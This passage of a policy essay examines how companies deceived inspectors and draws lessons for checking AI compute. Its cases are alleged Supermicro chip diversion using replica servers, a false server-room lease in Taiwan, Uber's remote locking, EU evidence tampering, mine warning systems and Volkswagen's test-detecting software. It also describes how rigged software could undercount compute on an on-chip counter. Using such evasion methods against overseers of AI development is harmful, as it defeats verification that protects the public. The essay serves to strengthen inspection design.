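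Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four conspiracy counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, and his sentencing is set for 8 September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial to March 2027, according to Rubenfeld (2026) in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. Chang remains a fugitive.

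Supermicro is not a defendant, as it noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), and its chief executive calls it a victim of the scheme. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. Its Home Affairs Ministry complained in November 2026 that Supermicro had given only limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Supermicro disputes this.

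### A test that would have worked despite the warning

The effort the conspirators put into the stickers suggests that they expected inspectors to check serial numbers against a list. A non-working replica would fail almost any test that involved switching it on, and if nearly all the servers were fake, inspectors would have needed to test only one. Advance notice would hardly have helped the conspirators pass such a test, because they would have needed working servers and had sent theirs to China.

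Switching on a server in a warehouse is awkward because it draws so much power. But inspectors could have taken a few servers to a nearby data center, or at least opened the cases. They could also have asked why the servers were in boxes, since a company that left 10,000 chips unused for 200 days would give up about $96 million at a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

An unannounced visit in the autumn of 2025 might also have exposed the scheme. The conspirators allegedly had to relabel replicas for the December inspection, so their earlier labels may not have matched the Commerce Department's list. But if they had kept a fully labeled set on display all year, a surprise inspection that checked only labels would have been no more likely to expose the scheme than an announced one.

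### A false lease in Taiwan

Prosecutors in Taiwan describe a smaller deception that didn't need replicas, because the inspectors visited before the servers arrived. 聯合新聞網's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*, a Taiwanese news report, covers a case against eight people over the resale of Supermicro servers to China. On 10 September 2025, Supermicro and Nvidia sent staff to check the server room where a buyer, Feihu Technology, planned to install 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips.

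The buyer had presented a price quotation from the server room's owner as a lease, and the room was too small for 130 servers. Prosecutors say that a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch knew both facts, hid them from Nvidia's reviewers, and pressed the company to speed up the sale before the review was complete. The buyer passed the check, and Supermicro delivered the servers in three stages.

The inspectors could have checked the claim against the room's power supply. A server with eight B300 chips draws about 14 kilowatts, so 130 of them need about 1.8 megawatts before cooling, and the room's owner would know whether the room could supply that much. Landlords' records are usually good evidence because the buyer can't edit them. But one of the defendants in this case is a project manager at the company that owns the room. He denies wrongdoing and compares his employer's role to a landlord's.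 If the prosecutors are right about him, inspectors who asked the company might have received another false answer.

The scheme collapsed when the group tried to ship the last 56 servers to Japan for transfer elsewhere. Taiwan's customs service demanded an export permit for strategic goods, and officials found false information in the application.

### How the United States checks exported chips

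The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, calls its visits end-use checks. Before a sale, officials may check that the buyer exists and has a plausible use for the goods. After delivery, they may check that the goods arrived and are still there. Export control officers at American embassies do much of this work, with help from the department's trade staff abroad and agents who fly in from the United States.

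The bureau had only about a dozen of these officers abroad in 2025. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that year that one officer covered both Southeast Asia and Australasia. In recent years the bureau has carried out more than 1,000 checks a year, on every kind of controlled export from machine tools to aircraft parts. An officer with this workload can't spend a week testing servers in one warehouse.

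American officials have no right to enter a foreign company's premises, so they need the consent of the company and often of the host government. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits and its officials usually attend. Under an American policy from October 2022, if the host government prevents a check for 60 days after a request, the bureau can put the company on its list of unverified buyers. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the Entity List, which cuts off most exports. The policy puts pressure on governments to cooperate, but a company could have two months' warning if the ministry passed on the request. There doesn't seem to be a published notice period for Southeast Asia.

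Before 19 November 2026, a company based in Thailand could generally buy advanced chips without an American license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect that day, requires licenses for sales to Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there will divert chips. It exempts companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States if they meet reporting requirements.

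The rule also covers Chinese companies that use chips abroad without importing them. Exporters now need a license if they know a data center will supply significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country on an American restricted list. Data centers that already supplied such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking who directly or indirectly owns or controls them.

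Due diligence would have been weak protection against the alleged Supermicro scheme, because its organizers spent much of their effort forging the documents that a diligent seller would read. A license helps more because it involves an official who doesn't earn a commission on the sale, and because the bureau can attach conditions, such as access for inspectors. The rule also amends the export regulations on record-keeping, which have long required companies to keep records of a sale for five years and produce them on request.

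The bureau's summary of the rule describes no new power to inspect data centers. The bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing, which might persuade some of them to admit inspectors faster. But four of the five countries with the new license requirement are in Southeast Asia, and if the region still has only one officer, most of the extra scrutiny will be of documents.

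### Surprise visits that companies still obstructed

In May 2015 Quebec tax investigators arrived at Uber's Montreal office with a search warrant. Staff alerted headquarters in San Francisco, where engineers remotely locked the office's computers. Uber challenged the search in court, and in 2016 a Quebec Superior Court judge wrote that the company's actions looked like an attempt to obstruct justice. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Uber had used its remote-locking system, nicknamed Ripley, at least two dozen times in offices outside the United States. Uber replied that companies need to protect their data and that it cooperates with lawful investigations.

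The investigators in Montreal took the office completely by surprise and reached its computers, but people in another country controlled access to the data. Inspectors could face the same problem at an AI developer's office in Dublin if its servers were in Texas. A standing order to keep the data, or a copy of the logs held by a cloud company, would protect the evidence better than a faster entry.

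Companies have also tampered with evidence during the European Commission's unannounced competition inspections. The Commission has imposed fines for it in several cases:

- **E.ON, €38 million (2008).** In May 2006 inspectors sealed a room of documents at the German energy company's offices and returned the next morning to find that someone had disturbed the seal. E.ON blamed vibration and a cleaning product. The EU courts upheld the fine, and the Commission didn't have to prove that any document was missing.
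- **Energetický a průmyslový holding, €2.5 million (2012).** Inspectors at this Czech energy company asked it to block several email accounts. Someone changed the password of one so that its owner could get back in, and an employee had incoming messages diverted away from others.
- **International Flavors & Fragrances, €15.9 million (2024).** A senior employee deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor after learning that inspectors had arrived. The inspectors noticed, and the company helped them recover the messages, which halved the fine.

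In the Czech case, the inspectors told the company which accounts they cared about, then relied on its IT staff to block those accounts. An inspector who asks a developer to freeze the logs of one training run takes the same risk. It would be safer to copy the logs first, or ask the developer to freeze everything.

In the most serious of these cases, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners on 5 April 2010. American law requires several inspections of each underground mine every year and forbids anyone to give advance notice of them. The federal regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, concluded in 2011 that the mine's operator had routinely warned its crews anyway. When an inspector reached the gate, guards radioed the office, and staff phoned the crews underground, who could then improve the ventilation or cover up coal dust before the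 inspector reached them.

The regulator also found that the operator kept two sets of books. Foremen recorded hazards in an internal production and maintenance book but left many of them out of the official book that inspectors read. A court sent the mine's head of security to prison for lying to investigators about the warnings and trying to have documents destroyed. A superintendent pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included giving warnings.

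A surprise visit therefore works only if inspectors reach the evidence before someone can warn the people who control it. At Upper Big Branch, inspectors had to travel through miles of tunnels, and at a data center they might spend half an hour at the security desk while an operator stops a job. After the explosion, mine inspectors started taking control of a mine's phones on arrival. That would be of limited use at an AI company, where anyone with a mobile phone can message a colleague who has remote access to the cluster.

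### Volkswagen's predictable test

Volkswagen installed software in its cars that detected official emissions tests, so the company didn't need to know in advance when a test would take place. These tests were run on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published pattern of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation in September 2015, the software detected a test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. It switched on the full emissions controls only during tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

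Volkswagen sold more than half a million cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions while they ran. A regulator could have chosen one of these cars at random and given it the standard laboratory test without notice, and it would still have passed. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by measuring them with portable instruments while driving on ordinary roads. One of the two Volkswagens they tested emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides. The company gave regulators false explanations for more than a year before admitting what it had done, and it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

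After the scandal, the agency told carmakers that it would add tests under other driving conditions but did not say which. AI inspectors could take the same precaution with instruments that the developer might control. If they always test an on-chip operation counter with the same calculation, rigged software could detect that calculation, count it correctly, and undercount at all other times. Inspectors could instead vary the calculation, or compare the counter with a power meter during the developer's normal work.

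### Four ways to deceive an inspector

These deceptions depended on advance warning, a predictable test, remote control of the evidence, or someone who betrayed the inspection from within, and some involved more than one of these.

| Case | What made the deception possible | What an unannounced visit would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, company audit (alleged) | Warning and a compromised auditor | Little, if the auditor still accepted photos |
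| Supermicro, Commerce inspection (alleged) | Warning, and perhaps a predictable check of labels | Probably a lot, unless the replicas were always ready |
| Taiwan server room (alleged) | A compromised insider and a false lease | Very little |
| Uber | Remote control of the evidence | Nothing, because the visit was already unannounced |
| EU competition cases | Control of documents and accounts after inspectors arrived | Nothing, because the visits were already unannounced |
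| Volkswagen | A predictable test | Nothing |
| Upper Big Branch | A warning sent after inspectors arrived, and false books | Nothing unless inspectors reached the crews first |

Surprise alone seems likely to have prevented the deception only in the Commerce Department's inspection. A compromised auditor is dangerous with or without notice, and the remedy is independence, which the Gujarat trial tested. The danger extends beyond outside firms that depend on a client's fees. In the Supermicro case, Chang allegedly helped arrange for a "friendly" auditor to carry out a lenient check of a sale he was promoting. At a minimum, people who profit from a sale or a training run should have no say in who inspects it.

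Surprise can still be useful. In the EU cases, people who learned of an inspection when it began had to act in a hurry, and they left a disturbed seal, a changed password and recoverable messages. The people who staged the warehouse for Supermicro's audit had time to make thousands of replicas. A company that has to improvise is more likely to obstruct an inspection in an obvious way. A regulator can punish that obstruction even if it never learns what the company was hiding, as when the Commission fined E.ON €38 million without showing that anyone had removed a document.

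This argument holds only if the penalty is larger than the benefit of destroying the evidence. The fine for the deleted WhatsApp messages was about 0.15% of the company's annual turnover. A developer that had broken a compute limit to gain a year's lead over its competitors might accept a fine of that size.

### The deceptions nobody knows about

All these deceptions became public because something went wrong for the deceivers. University researchers happened to test two Volkswagens on the road, customs officials in Taiwan asked for a permit, and a mine exploded. The list leaves out deceptions that were never discovered and the many inspections at which nobody tried to deceive the inspectors, so it shows what kinds of deception are possible but not how common deception is.

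Documented cases are also a poor guide to which methods are most common. If half of all hasty deletions were discovered but only one in 20 carefully staged warehouses, ten known cases of each would mean that about 20 deletions and 200 staged warehouses had occurred. Hasty obstruction is probably easier to notice because inspectors are in the building when it happens. Surprise inspections may therefore seem to force cheats into clumsy mistakes partly because only the clumsy cheats are caught and listed.

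Which cases become public also depends on prosecutors and journalists, who are more likely to pursue a $2.5 billion scheme than the false lease of a small server room. Courts publish detailed accounts in some countries and very little in others. Investigators have looked hardest in Southeast Asia and Taiwan, so this list does not show that AI chips disappear mainly through those places.

The Commerce Department could get a better estimate by repeating some of its own inspections. It could pick 100 sites at random from those that had recently passed an end-use check, send different officers without notice, and have them switch on a few servers at each. If 3% of the sites had fakes and the second visit never missed them, there would be less than a 5% chance of finding none in 100 visits:

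0.97^100 ≈ 0.048

A clean result would therefore be fairly good evidence that fewer than about 3% of approved sites were deceiving inspectors in this way. The repeat visits would take up perhaps a tenth of the bureau's yearly checks, and in many countries the host government would have to agree to visits the company doesn't know about.
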